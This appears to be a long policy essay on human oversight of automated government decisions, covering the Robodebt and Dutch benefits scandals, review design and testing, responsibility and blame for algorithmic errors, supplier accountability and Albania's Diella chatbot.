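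Australians learned much more about what individuals had done, but few of those individuals were penalised. Morrison apologised as prime minister in June 2020 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report*, 2024). In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred him and five officials to the anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate. It reconsidered only after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by misleading Social Services and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison.

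Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face trial on these findings. The anti-corruption commission said it did not have enough admissible evidence, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made to it. The public service's own investigation found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct, but several had already left and could no longer face most sanctions. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that all investigations arising from the Royal Commission are now finished. The government had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's account without warning. She told reporters the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

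Morrison welcomed the outcome. He said in a statement reported by AAP that he had relied on his department's advice and that the advice was wrong. The anti-corruption commission's findings support his claim that the advice was wrong. They also leave no minister personally penalised for a scheme that the cabinet approved and whose debts a court declared had no lawful basis.

The government first refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. A class action settlement then added A$112 million. Lawyers reopened that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new information, and in June 2026 a judge approved another A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. In September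 parliament passed a bill that will exempt the payments from tax and benefit income tests, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

The Dutch promised far more per family and had trouble deciding who qualified. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) reported on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that at least 20,000 parents had received €30,000 or more without being real victims, despite warnings from officials. That would amount to at least €600 million. The number is uncertain because NRC relied on seven insiders and internal messages, not on a recheck of every file. Money could not undo some of the harm. Courts had removed 3,104 children from affected families, though they might have removed some of them anyway. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help with a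 removal, and in 23 cases the children were back home.

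## Designing review that works, and choosing something else where it cannot

An agency can design an excellent review process for a system it should never have bought. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), too many American state leaders decide how to use AI without first deciding whether it is appropriate. Answering that question first also makes the later choices easier, because it determines how much work remains for a reviewer.

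### Whether to use the system

Green would rule out some uses entirely. Critics of police facial recognition, for example, argue that neither better accuracy nor better reviewers would make it just. Green would judge other uses by how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the software. That trust has to be based on rigorous, open tests, with stronger evidence when the stakes are higher.

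| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Software less trustworthy | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows that it helps | Only people |
| Software more trustworthy | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows that it helps |

Parts of the same housing claim can belong in different cells. Good software could decide alone whether a claimant's current earnings are below the limit, because that is a matter of fact. A person should decide whether she had a good reason for leaving her job, if the rules make that relevant. Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse where the software is reliable and the decision needs little discretion. At the other extreme, the EDPS advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly.

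An agency can also restrict software to the outcomes that do the least harm when they are wrong. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has done this since 2018 with visitor visa applications from China and India, according to its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). The system can find that a simple application meets the eligibility rules, but it cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal. An officer then checks for security and criminal concerns and makes the final decision. IRCC reports that it assesses the eligibility of simple applications 87 percent faster this way.

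The software may still influence refusals, because an officer could take the lack of an automatic approval as a bad sign. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), which covers similar tools for work permits, describes two precautions: officers see the sorting result in neutral form, and their manual states that it implies nothing about risk. Hiding the result would be safer than telling officers to ignore it.

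The department also sends some automatically approved visa applications for full human review. This can reveal approvals an officer would not have given, but not simple applications the software wrongly left in the slower queue.

### Which cases a person sees

An agency can send reviewers every case, only the cases that cross some threshold, or a random sample. Reviewing every case gives each claimant some protection before the decision takes effect, if the reviewers have enough time. A threshold concentrates their time on the cases that seem most doubtful or most serious. A random sample shows how well the system works overall, but it directly helps only the claimants whose files are in it.

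The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of reviewer. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) discusses software that flags cases for investigation when their risk is above a threshold. With a threshold of zero, people would have to examine every case. As the threshold rises, people examine fewer cases and the software has more influence. Setting the threshold means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case. Engstrom and Ho think the public should have a say in that decision because it is not purely technical.

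Even a published threshold may be a poor guide to how many cases a person will see. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested a rule that sends uncertain outputs to a human, as British guidance describes. GPT-4o, an older language model, sorted 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke used eight setups, which varied in such things as whether the prompt included examples or asked the model to reason first. With each setup, the model chose the same topic as human coders for 68 to 70 percent of the questions.

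Yorke then applied the same review rule to each setup, flagging any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9 percent to 41.0 percent. An agency with 10,000 outputs would therefore have between 90 and 4,100 files to review, depending on the setup. With the default setup, the rule flagged 36 percent of answers, and 16 percent of the unflagged answers differed from the human coding. With a setup that made the model reason step by step, the rule flagged almost no answers, and nearly a third of the unflagged ones differed from the human coding.

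Part of this spread may come from how Yorke extracted the scores. When the model reasoned before answering, the procedure could pick up a score from before the final answer. The result is still a useful warning, because an agency could make the same mistake without noticing. But the study involved no reviewers, so it cannot show what they would have decided. It shows that technical settings can determine what reviewers see. Because it used only one model and one task, it does not show how often this happens in government.

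Sending a person only the questions on which the setups disagree has a similar weakness. On 191 questions, about 16 percent, all eight setups gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. A reviewer would have seen none of these, though the human coders may have been wrong about some of them.

### What the hours buy

Suppose the housing agency decides 10,000 claims a year and each official has 1,500 hours a year for casework. Reviewing each claim for 6 minutes takes 1,000 hours, which is less than one full-time reviewer's work. Reviewing each for 30 minutes, which is enough to read the file and perhaps ring an employer, takes 5,000 hours and more than three full-time reviewers. If the agency promises to review every claim but pays for only 1,000 hours, it has in effect chosen to spend an average of 6 minutes on each.

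The same 1,000 hours would allow 2,000 reviews of 30 minutes each. If the software recommends refusing 2,000 claims, a person could check each one properly before the refusal letter goes out. The agency would then approve the other 8,000 without individual review. Checking a random 400 of those would take another 200 hours. If 12 of the 400 were wrong, the best estimate would be 240 mistakes among the 8,000, with a plausible range of about 140 to 410.

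The catch rates determine which plan corrects more mistakes. Suppose there are 400 wrong refusals and 240 wrong approvals. If a 6-minute review catches one mistake in ten, reviewing everything corrects 64 of the 640 mistakes. If a 30-minute review catches six in ten, reviewing only the refusals corrects 240 of the 400 wrong refusals. These catch rates are invented, and an agency would have to measure its own.

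"Approval" here has to mean approval in full, because a claimant who gets half of what she is due has also lost money. Wrong approvals can also hurt claimants if the agency later demands the money back.

### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs the legal power to replace a decision with a different one, which Australia's aged-care delegates lack. The reviewer also needs information that the software lacks, as the social workers in the Colorado child-protection trial had. To get such information, the housing caseworker must be able to contact the employer.

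The EDPS checklist adds that reviewers should have no other tasks while they review, rotate between tasks so that checking does not become a habit, and have breaks between demanding decisions. For decisions with serious effects, such as withdrawing someone's funds, the EDPS suggests that two people review the case independently, with a set procedure for resolving disagreements. For the housing agency, this would increase the time needed to check 2,000 refusals from 1,000 hours to 2,000. The second check is much less useful if that reviewer can see what the first one decided.

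Green cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The extra step uses up some of the time the software was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for the cases that already get 30 minutes.

Feedback may help more than explanations. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter 2023) reports an online experiment that tested both. A simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants notice the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both their detection of the bias and their decisions. The benefits agency could copy this by telling caseworkers when a refusal they confirmed turns out to be wrong. Walter expects feedback to work best where the software, the task and the staff stay the same, so what caseworkers learn about one version of the software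 may mislead them about the next.

Good working conditions may not be enough to make review work. Green points to an old problem with automation, in which an agency adopts software because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check the predictions. Checking can be harder than making the original prediction, and more training doesn't solve that. The objection is strongest for forecasts such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, because reviewers can't look up the answer. It is much weaker for housing claims, because a caseworker who is worse than the software at sorting thousands of files can still find out when one claimant's job ended.

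### Testing the reviewers

An agency can use a checklist to confirm that its reviewers have good working conditions without knowing whether they catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares such checklists with empirical tests. A checklist can show that a stop button exists and that the reviewer has heard of automation bias, but the agency has to observe or test her to find out whether she notices a wrong output and presses the button.

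Testing is expensive because it needs people who know how to run such studies, results from one office may not apply to another, and the agency may have to repeat the work when the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by testing where a checklist is inconclusive. But an agency can get a clear result from a checklist and still catch no errors, so it seems better to decide whether to test by how serious the decisions are. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, an agency could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. The agency should therefore set a pass mark before it sees the results.

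Planting errors, which the privacy regulators call "secret shopping", is the most direct way to measure the catch rate. If reviewers correct 30 of 50 planted mistakes, the estimated catch rate is 60 percent, though with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 72 percent. The test should also count how often reviewers reject sound recommendations, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The planted mistakes should resemble real ones, perhaps copied from decisions the agency lost on appeal, because obvious mistakes make reviewers look better than they are. The EDPS would allow such tests only if they neither harm the people affected nor disrupt the reviewers' work, so the agency must make sure no planted refusal reaches a claimant.

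**Blind decisions** are made without the software, so that an agency can compare them with decisions made with it. Engstrom and Ho propose that whenever an agency adopts a system, staff should decide a random set of cases without its help. If the caseworkers who see the recommendations refuse many more claims than those who don't, the software is changing decisions, and the agency can investigate which group is right. Deciding cases without the software also keeps some staff in practice and gives the agency a standard to hold a contractor to.

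Engstrom and Ho acknowledge that the comparison has some weaknesses. Staff who have used the software for years may look only for the problems it usually flags, even when it is switched off. Staff who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard to outperform it, while those who like it may make less effort. Engstrom and Ho suggest using teams and including people who had long experience before the system arrived. Agencies also have little incentive to look for failures in software they have just bought, so someone may have to require them to make the comparison.

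**Logged reasons** help explain the results of the other tests. The Global Privacy Assembly wants reviewers to document their decisions, particularly when they reject the system's output, so that the organisation can find patterns of error. But if only rejections need a written reason, agreeing takes less work than rejecting, as with the Home Office's immigration tool. An agency can avoid this by requiring reviewers to write one line either way, naming the evidence that settled the case. An auditor can use a reason such as "Payslip shows job ended 3 March", but not "agree with recommendation".

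Walter proposes requiring such tests for every high-risk use. At a minimum, they would compare the results of human review with what would have happened without it. If review fails to prevent harm or makes things worse, Walter thinks the law should restrict or prohibit that review. The agency would still have to deal with the software's own mistakes by fixing them, using the software for fewer tasks, or giving it up.

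### Approval before use

Green's proposal, institutional oversight, would put the main safeguard earlier. For high-stakes decisions, an agency would first have to publish a report showing that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the system. The report would also have to explain how the agency will monitor staff use of the algorithm afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

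In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the system. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. A department publishes a report on the proposed uses and effects, and the council discusses it at a public meeting before voting.

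Walter and Green largely agree that an agency should rely on human reviewers only after testing them. Walter argues against abandoning human oversight altogether and cites Green as someone who would, but Green explicitly rejects simply removing it. Green is more doubtful than Walter that training and better design can solve the problem, and wants elected bodies as well as experts to decide.

A more serious difficulty is that approval comes before the system has been used much. Engstrom and Ho argue that the American procedure for consulting the public on new rules is slow enough to discourage useful projects, and that the model may have changed by the time an agency puts it into use. Green's plan for continued monitoring deals with some of this, but not with an elected body that wants a harsh system. The Dutch parliament, for example, had called for toughness on benefit fraud before it condemned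 the results.

### Checking the process instead of each decision

Some critics think individual review is the wrong starting point. Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI?*, compares it to an 1865 British law that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, argues that the oversight system as a whole should have authority, competence and independence, without a human checkpoint in every decision. The main risk of AI is the same error repeated many times, and Palmer would control it with tests before use, live monitoring and "circuit breakers" that halt a system when it goes wrong. The housing agency could, for instance, stop all automatic refusals if the refusal rate for newly unemployed people suddenly doubled.

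This would probably have caught the housing error sooner than a caseworker who sees one file at a time. But Palmer's essay is an argument from analogy and offers no measurements. The suggestion that a different AI model could do much of the reviewing also needs testing. Yorke's eight setups disagreed with the human coders in many of the same places, but they all used the same model, so the result does not show whether a different model would have made the same mistakes.

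Palmer also keeps an exception for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual, where a human should still be able to hear the person and change the outcome. Refusing someone's housing benefit would surely qualify. So for the decisions that matter most to claimants, Palmer and supporters of individual review disagree mainly about whether a human reviewer should step in before or after the refusal takes effect.

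### Audit and appeal

Independent auditors can examine the whole system, including its human reviewers, and find patterns that people handling single cases would miss. The EDPS recommends outside audits that cover the staff's role as well as the software, alongside regular internal checks of perhaps 10 percent of the logs. The sample should include both favourable and unfavourable decisions, because an agency that examines only complaints will learn little about the cases it wrongly approved.

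Auditors need access that the agency may not have the power to give. Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues report in *Governing with AI* that governments often lack documentation and audit trails for systems they buy, and that confidentiality clauses can block scrutiny. They suggest joint purchasing so that governments can demand audit rights together. Engstrom and Ho consider a permanent oversight board inside each agency, but worry that it would take up scarce experts and have little evidence to work with unless somebody also measured the system's effects.

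Unlike an audit, an appeal gives the claimant a new decision in her own case. Régis and colleagues recommend the "AI objection" of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which lets a person have an automated decision reset and reconsidered by a human without any procedural disadvantage. The claimant therefore doesn't have to prove that the software was wrong.

She still has to know there is something to object to. Régis and colleagues note that two thirds of people in South Africa have never heard of AI or understand little about it. Even in Canada, visa applicants who are refused or face long delays say they often can't tell whether automated sorting affected their case, according to the Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*.

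Courts have trouble addressing the underlying fault in an algorithm. Engstrom and Ho describe a case from Arkansas, where an algorithm replaced nurses in deciding how many hours of care disabled people would receive. A legal aid lawyer obtained the algorithm as a 21-page printout that was extremely hard to scrutinise. The court stopped the state from using it because the state had failed to notify people of the change, not because the judges had found the allocations wrong.

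Palmer has to answer the objection that correction after the fact puts the burden on people already harmed. The Global Privacy Assembly considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if a person can seek a remedy only after feeling the effects of the decision. A claimant who wins her appeal after three months may already have lost her home. An agency that relies on appeals should therefore at least keep paying existing claimants until it has decided their cases, and check refusals of new claims before they take effect.

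It can also use one person's appeal to help others. If the woman shows that the software counted pay from a job she had lost, the agency can search its records for other refusals with the same pattern and reopen them without waiting for complaints.

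## Deciding who answers: officials, ministers and suppliers

An appeal can restore the woman's housing benefit without anyone explaining why the agency refused it. Suppose a member of parliament then asks who was responsible. The caseworker had three minutes for the file and didn't know when the job had ended. The programmers never saw the claim, and the minister had never heard of it. If all these excuses are valid, nobody is to blame, even though dozens of people contributed to the refusal.

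### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument has four steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had some control over it and knew, or should have known, that it could happen.
2. The caseworker had neither the information to see the mistake nor the time to look for it.
3. The people who designed and bought the software did not decide this claim and could not have foreseen how the software would treat it.
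4. Nobody else decided it either, so nobody deserves blame.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the argument its best-known form in *The responsibility gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible if she ignores the manual, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't work as the manual describes. But a machine that keeps learning while in use can behave in ways that neither could predict, and Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either of them. He didn't think giving up such machines was realistic.

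The housing software is a poor example of this if it runs on hand-coded rules. Anyone who had tried it on ten invented claims from newly unemployed people would have seen the mistake, so the third step fails. Not knowing is an excuse only for someone who had no good reason to find out. The second step is true of the caseworker, but it also suggests that the manager who chose to give her 150 files a day is responsible.

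The argument is stronger if the software learned its rules from past cases, passed sensible tests and then refused the woman's claim because of some rare combination of facts. Nobody could have predicted that refusal, but the agency would still know roughly how often the software goes wrong. If tests show that 4 percent of its refusals are mistaken and it refuses 2,000 claims a year, the head of the programme knows that about 80 people will wrongly lose their benefit each year. She can know this without knowing who they will be, just as a road engineer can know that a junction is dangerous without knowing who will crash there.

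She might have a good defence. If caseworkers on their own used to wrongly refuse 150 people, 80 is an improvement, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for wrongly refusing the woman. In that narrow sense, there can be a gap in responsibility. But someone accepted the risk and can explain why it was worth taking, and the agency can still pay the woman what it owes her.

Daniel Tigard takes a similar view in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), which rejects Matthias's conclusion. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology and that includes demanding an answer as well as assigning blame. This is useful for a parliament, which can demand an answer from the head of the programme before it knows whether she did anything wrong. Someone who wants to know whose fault the refusal was may still find it evasive.

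Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that AI need not dissolve responsibility. They call arrangements in which responsibility is lost between a machine and an organisation "ethics sinks", and argue that these result from decisions about how to design both. On their view, if a caseworker can't check anything, the agency designed the role that way and could have designed it differently.

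### Too many people instead of none

In government, the more common difficulty is probably that too many people each have a little control. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In the housing case, an analyst might have chosen the tax record as the measure of income, a lawyer might have cleared it, and a project manager might have skipped a test to meet a deadline. Each could reasonably have expected one of the others to notice the error.

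Thompson's answer resembles the approach Bovens prefers. Each official is responsible for her own part if she helped to cause the outcome and didn't act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. She isn't excused because someone else would have done the same in her place. This approach can handle the lawyer who blames the analyst, but it works less well when several small failings add up to a large harm. An inquiry might correctly conclude that three officials each deserve a mild reprimand, even if the woman has lost her home.

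The convention that ministers answer for their departments avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on personal fault. The usual British statement of it dates from 1954, when the agriculture minister resigned after officials mishandled farmland the state had bought at Crichel Down. The home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, told parliament that a minister need not defend misconduct he knew nothing about, but must still account to parliament for the fact that something went wrong. Under that rule, the minister owes an explanation of the refusal and a plan for preventing others like it, even if she hadn't known about the software.

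This kind of responsibility can become a formality, as when a minister "takes full responsibility" and nothing follows. The Dutch cabinet's resignation also told voters little about who had done what. So parliament needs to put both questions, one to the minister about the department and one to individuals about their own decisions. For the housing claim, the answers might divide up like this:

| Who | What they controlled | What they should explain |
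|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | One click, with three minutes to decide | Whether she told anyone that she couldn't check files properly |
| Her manager | The target of 150 files a day | Why the target left no time for checks |
| Head of the programme | The criteria and the tests before launch | Why past earnings counted as current income |
| Supplier | How the software applied the criteria | Whether it warned the agency about using tax records |
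| Minister | Whether to use the system, and the budget for review | Why the department used it and what has changed since |

### The person nearest the accident

Blame, however, often falls on a human operator who barely controlled the system, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator's role to that of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

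One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and coolant escaped. A light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Explanations of the accident still featured operator error prominently. The housing caseworker was in a similar position because her screen showed a recommendation but not the fact that would have proved it wrong.

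Elish's argument rests on case studies, so we can't tell from it how often operators are blamed unfairly. Operators can also deserve blame. For example, a caseworker who had half an hour to review the case and a letter from the former employer in the file would have no good excuse for clicking "confirm". Whether the blame is fair depends on how it compares with the control the operator had, and an inquiry can establish both.

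A responsibility gap and a crumple zone can exist in the same case. Philosophers who believe in the gap say that nobody deserves the blame, but a person can still be blamed in the way Elish describes.

Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) explains why office-holders might welcome such an arrangement. Hood, a political scientist, argues that blame requires people to see both an avoidable harm and someone responsible for it. Office-holders can therefore try to change how the harm looks, hand formal responsibility to somebody else, or choose policies and procedures that expose them to less blame. A fixed protocol is one such procedure, because an official who followed it correctly can't easily be accused of bad judgment. Software can help office-holders both follow a protocol and hand off responsibility, particularly if a contractor runs it.

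It would be too cynical to treat every formula as a way of dodging blame, because a rule that protects officials may also treat people more equally. The Australian government cited equal treatment as its reason for removing the override from its aged-care tool. A minister who publishes the formula and defends it in parliament remains largely answerable for it, which is one sign that the government isn't using it to dodge blame.

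### Do people blame officials less when an algorithm was involved?

Blame avoidance works only if the public accepts it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this in the United States with a story in which a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then causes another crash and kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both have recommended either probation or prison. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

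The first study combined two samples totaling 2,765 people. They blamed a judge who followed the algorithm's advice slightly more than one who decided alone, by 9 percent of the scale, or about 0.8 of a point. A judge who rejected the algorithm's advice to imprison the driver got about 6 percent more blame. People also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from software, and neither changed whether people would vote for the judge.

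In a second study of 1,423 people, the differences pointed the same way but were no longer statistically significant. The results suggest that the algorithm made little or no difference to how much people blamed the judge, and certainly didn't protect the judge from blame. A possible reason, also from the second study, is that people who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment assigned more blame. This accounted for about two thirds of the effect of agreeing with the algorithm, though Ozer and colleagues warn that this last result isn't very robust.

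Blame also varied with trust in experts. When the judge had overruled the algorithm, the participants who trusted experts most assigned about 33 percent more blame than those who trusted them least. Officials therefore have some reason to fear criticism for overriding software, but mainly from people who place a lot of trust in experts.

A Chinese experiment found the opposite. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) gave 1,098 citizens descriptions of administrative errors. Participants blamed the government less when AI had made the decision or helped to make it than when people had decided alone, and more when they learned how deserving the victims were. A newspaper story about the woman who had just lost her job might therefore offset some of the protection from blame that the software gave the agency, depending on the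 size of each effect.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference explains the results. The American experiment concerned a court, and its participants judged a single person who "holds the office", as one of them wrote. The Chinese experiment concerned an administrative office, and its participants judged the authorities in general. A judge who signs a decision resembles the caseworker more than the minister, so the American result doesn't show that voters would blame a minister as much as before.

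In an experiment unrelated to AI, reported in *Heuristics and Political Accountability in Complex Governance*, Bertelli and Van Ryzin asked 1,105 American adults about federal small business loans and agricultural inspections. Clear evidence of failure made people less willing to vote for the incumbent politician. The effect was weaker when they could identify an administrator responsible for the work.

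This suggests that a named human reviewer might protect a minister from blame better than the software does. If the caseworker's name is on the refusal letter, voters have someone else to blame. None of these experiments tested that directly. A direct test would describe a minister who bought the system, a wrong recommendation and a caseworker who confirmed it, and would leave the caseworker out of the version some participants read.

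Officials may also count on a protection from blame that voters don't give them. In Kentucky, a lenient recommendation made a lenient bail decision about 50 percent more likely in marginal cases, according to work by Albright that Ozer and colleagues discuss. Albright's explanation is that judges expected less blame for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation. If the American experiments are right, those judges were wrong about the public, but their belief still affected whether defendants went free or stayed in jail.

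### What suppliers owe, and to whom

Private companies build most of the algorithms that public bodies use for decisions of this kind. The legal scholar Harry Surden, whom Ozer and colleagues quote, worries that secret commercial tools move accountability from the public sector to the private one. The supplier may be the only one who knows how the tool works, and it may also owe nothing to the people the tool affects.

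Suppose the agency's contract lets the supplier keep its rules confidential. The minister tells parliament that she can't explain the refusal because the supplier won't disclose the method, and the supplier replies that it answers only to its customer. Both statements may be true. But the minister's department agreed to the confidentiality clause when it could have insisted on disclosure or bought something else. She has to answer for that decision, even though the clause now prevents her from explaining the refusal.

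Whether the supplier is at fault depends largely on what the agency ordered. If the specification said that current earnings decide eligibility, the supplier broke the contract by using annual tax totals instead. If the agency specified the tax totals, the supplier's only possible failing was not warning that they would mislead. In either case, the contract is between the supplier and the agency, so any damages under it go to the agency. The woman has to bring her own claim, normally against the agency that refused her.

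Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, wants enforceable accountability for both the AI that agencies run and the AI their vendors supply. Sill works for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, so the demand doesn't come only from people who favour more regulation. The consequence suppliers face at the moment is losing customers, which punishes them without obliging them to explain anything. Several American jurisdictions have dropped or declined contracts with the companies behind COMPAS, the reoffending score, and PredPol, which predicted where police should patrol.

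Responsibility can be harder to establish under newer arrangements than under a purchase. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that British officials called their work with AI companies "collaborations" and not "procurement" because they meant to develop the tools further, not use them off the shelf. The government has memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. These memoranda typically state intentions without setting out what the software must do or who pays if it fails. The departments may well sign contracts later. But if a benefits tool grew out of a collaboration, a parliamentary committee should ask for its specification, and would learn a good deal if none existed.

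### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a chatbot that had until then been an assistant on the government's website, would become a minister and make public tenders incorruptible. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

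Legally, Diella isn't a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, and that the president's decree approving the 16 members didn't list Diella. Article 2 of the decree made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. When journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether this was constitutional, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to CP24 (2025).

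On paper, Albania has less of a responsibility gap than most countries. The decree names the person who answers for the system, which few governments do for their benefits software. But a human procurement minister would be another person whom parliament could question and the prime minister could dismiss. Nobody can usefully cross-examine Diella about a tender, so accountability depends on Rama's willingness to answer. AI World also found it unclear whether supervision of tenders would really go through him, which a company that lost a contract because of an error would need to know.

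Fortune (2025) reported that opposition lawmakers saw the project as a way to hide graft. A critic in Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* argued more convincingly that politicians take responsibility, but that the government was presenting the machine as perfect and its decisions as beyond challenge. In Hood's terms, this would be unusually public blame avoidance. It may not work, because Rama has associated himself so closely with Diella that he would struggle to disown it.

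Much of this remains hypothetical, and it is premature to cite Albania as a country where AI awards contracts. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had any real role in decisions. The government had disclosed nothing about the system's code, training data or human supervision. In November 2026 Rama still described public procurement run entirely by AI as an aim, according to 24 Orë's *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi* (2026).

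Since then, prosecutors have accused senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that none of the accused had been indicted and that the suspect tenders didn't include Diella's development. Later that month police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). The actor Anila Bisha has also sued the government, alleging that it used her face and voice without permission, but the government denies this.

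The allegations bear on who would control Diella, but they don't show that it made a bad decision. AKSHI operates the system and, as Tirana Times notes, is an office under the prime minister's authority. If Diella ever evaluates tenders, anyone at AKSHI who can change its instructions can change the winners, and a corrupt official would need to influence one system instead of many evaluation panels. Asked about the arrests, Rama said that "we have to wait and see", Koha reported. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that Albania had created Diella to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

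### Could AI make government easier to question?

Rama's general claim has more respectable defenders, including Nick Caputo, an assistant professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, who has argued that AI could make bureaucracy "scrutable". If a member of parliament asks a caseworker why she refused a claim eight months ago, the caseworker will probably reconstruct a reason. A well-designed system can instead store the facts it used, the software version and the result. Ozer and colleagues see a further advantage in being able to rerun an algorithm with one fact changed.

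In the housing case, an investigator could identify the cause within minutes by entering the same claim with no current earnings and seeing the software approve it. She could then run the same test on every refusal that year, which no inquiry could do with 2,000 decisions made by caseworkers. The test requires the agency to have kept the old version of the software and the original data. With a language model, the second result may also differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the change in earnings.

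Records can also show who changed the rules. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) warns about the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in the US government. If AI ran welfare programmes, it argues, someone at the top could redirect them to favour one group "with a single prompt change". If officials ran them, the same change would require instructing hundreds of people, some of whom would object or talk to a journalist. Automation therefore concentrates responsibility, at least if the agency logs every change with a name and a date. Without such a log, the agency loses the people who might have objected and gains no record of who is responsible.

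The main objection, made by Broughel (2026) in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, is that Caputo assumes the reasoning an agency puts on record is the reasoning it used. His example is American rulemaking, where an agency must consider public comments and publish the basis for a new rule. He argues that agencies mostly make the real decisions outside this process, and that officials whose incentives stay the same will use AI to produce better-looking justifications. An agency could have a model write a courteous and detailed answer to each of 50,000 comments without reconsidering anything.

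Broughel's evidence is more mixed than that. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 offices that write such rules, almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. The offices were describing their own work, but comments do seem to have some effect. Broughel is more convincing about the harm that easily generated text does to public participation. Even before language models made fabrication easy, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated, according to New York's attorney general. An agency that can't tell real objections from generated ones can use that as a reason to ignore both.

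In the case of the refused benefit, the disagreement is about two kinds of document. One is a log that the system writes as it works, listing what it looked up and what it returned. The other is a letter of reasons that a language model drafts afterwards. A letter explaining that the claimant's earnings exceeded the limit might look much better than a bare "confirm" and be just as wrong. An auditor can test such a letter by changing the fact it relies on. If the letter cites the claimant's earnings but the software still refuses the claim when the earnings are set to zero, the stated reason wasn't the real one.

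In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that more capable agencies may not be more accountable and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he replies that Congress, the courts and the public could also use AI to examine agencies directly. That seems right but incomplete. A parliamentary committee can't read 10,000 logs, and software could pick out the 50 that look odd, but somebody would still have to ask the minister about them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, found that citizens consider humans more legitimate than AI systems in demanding an account.

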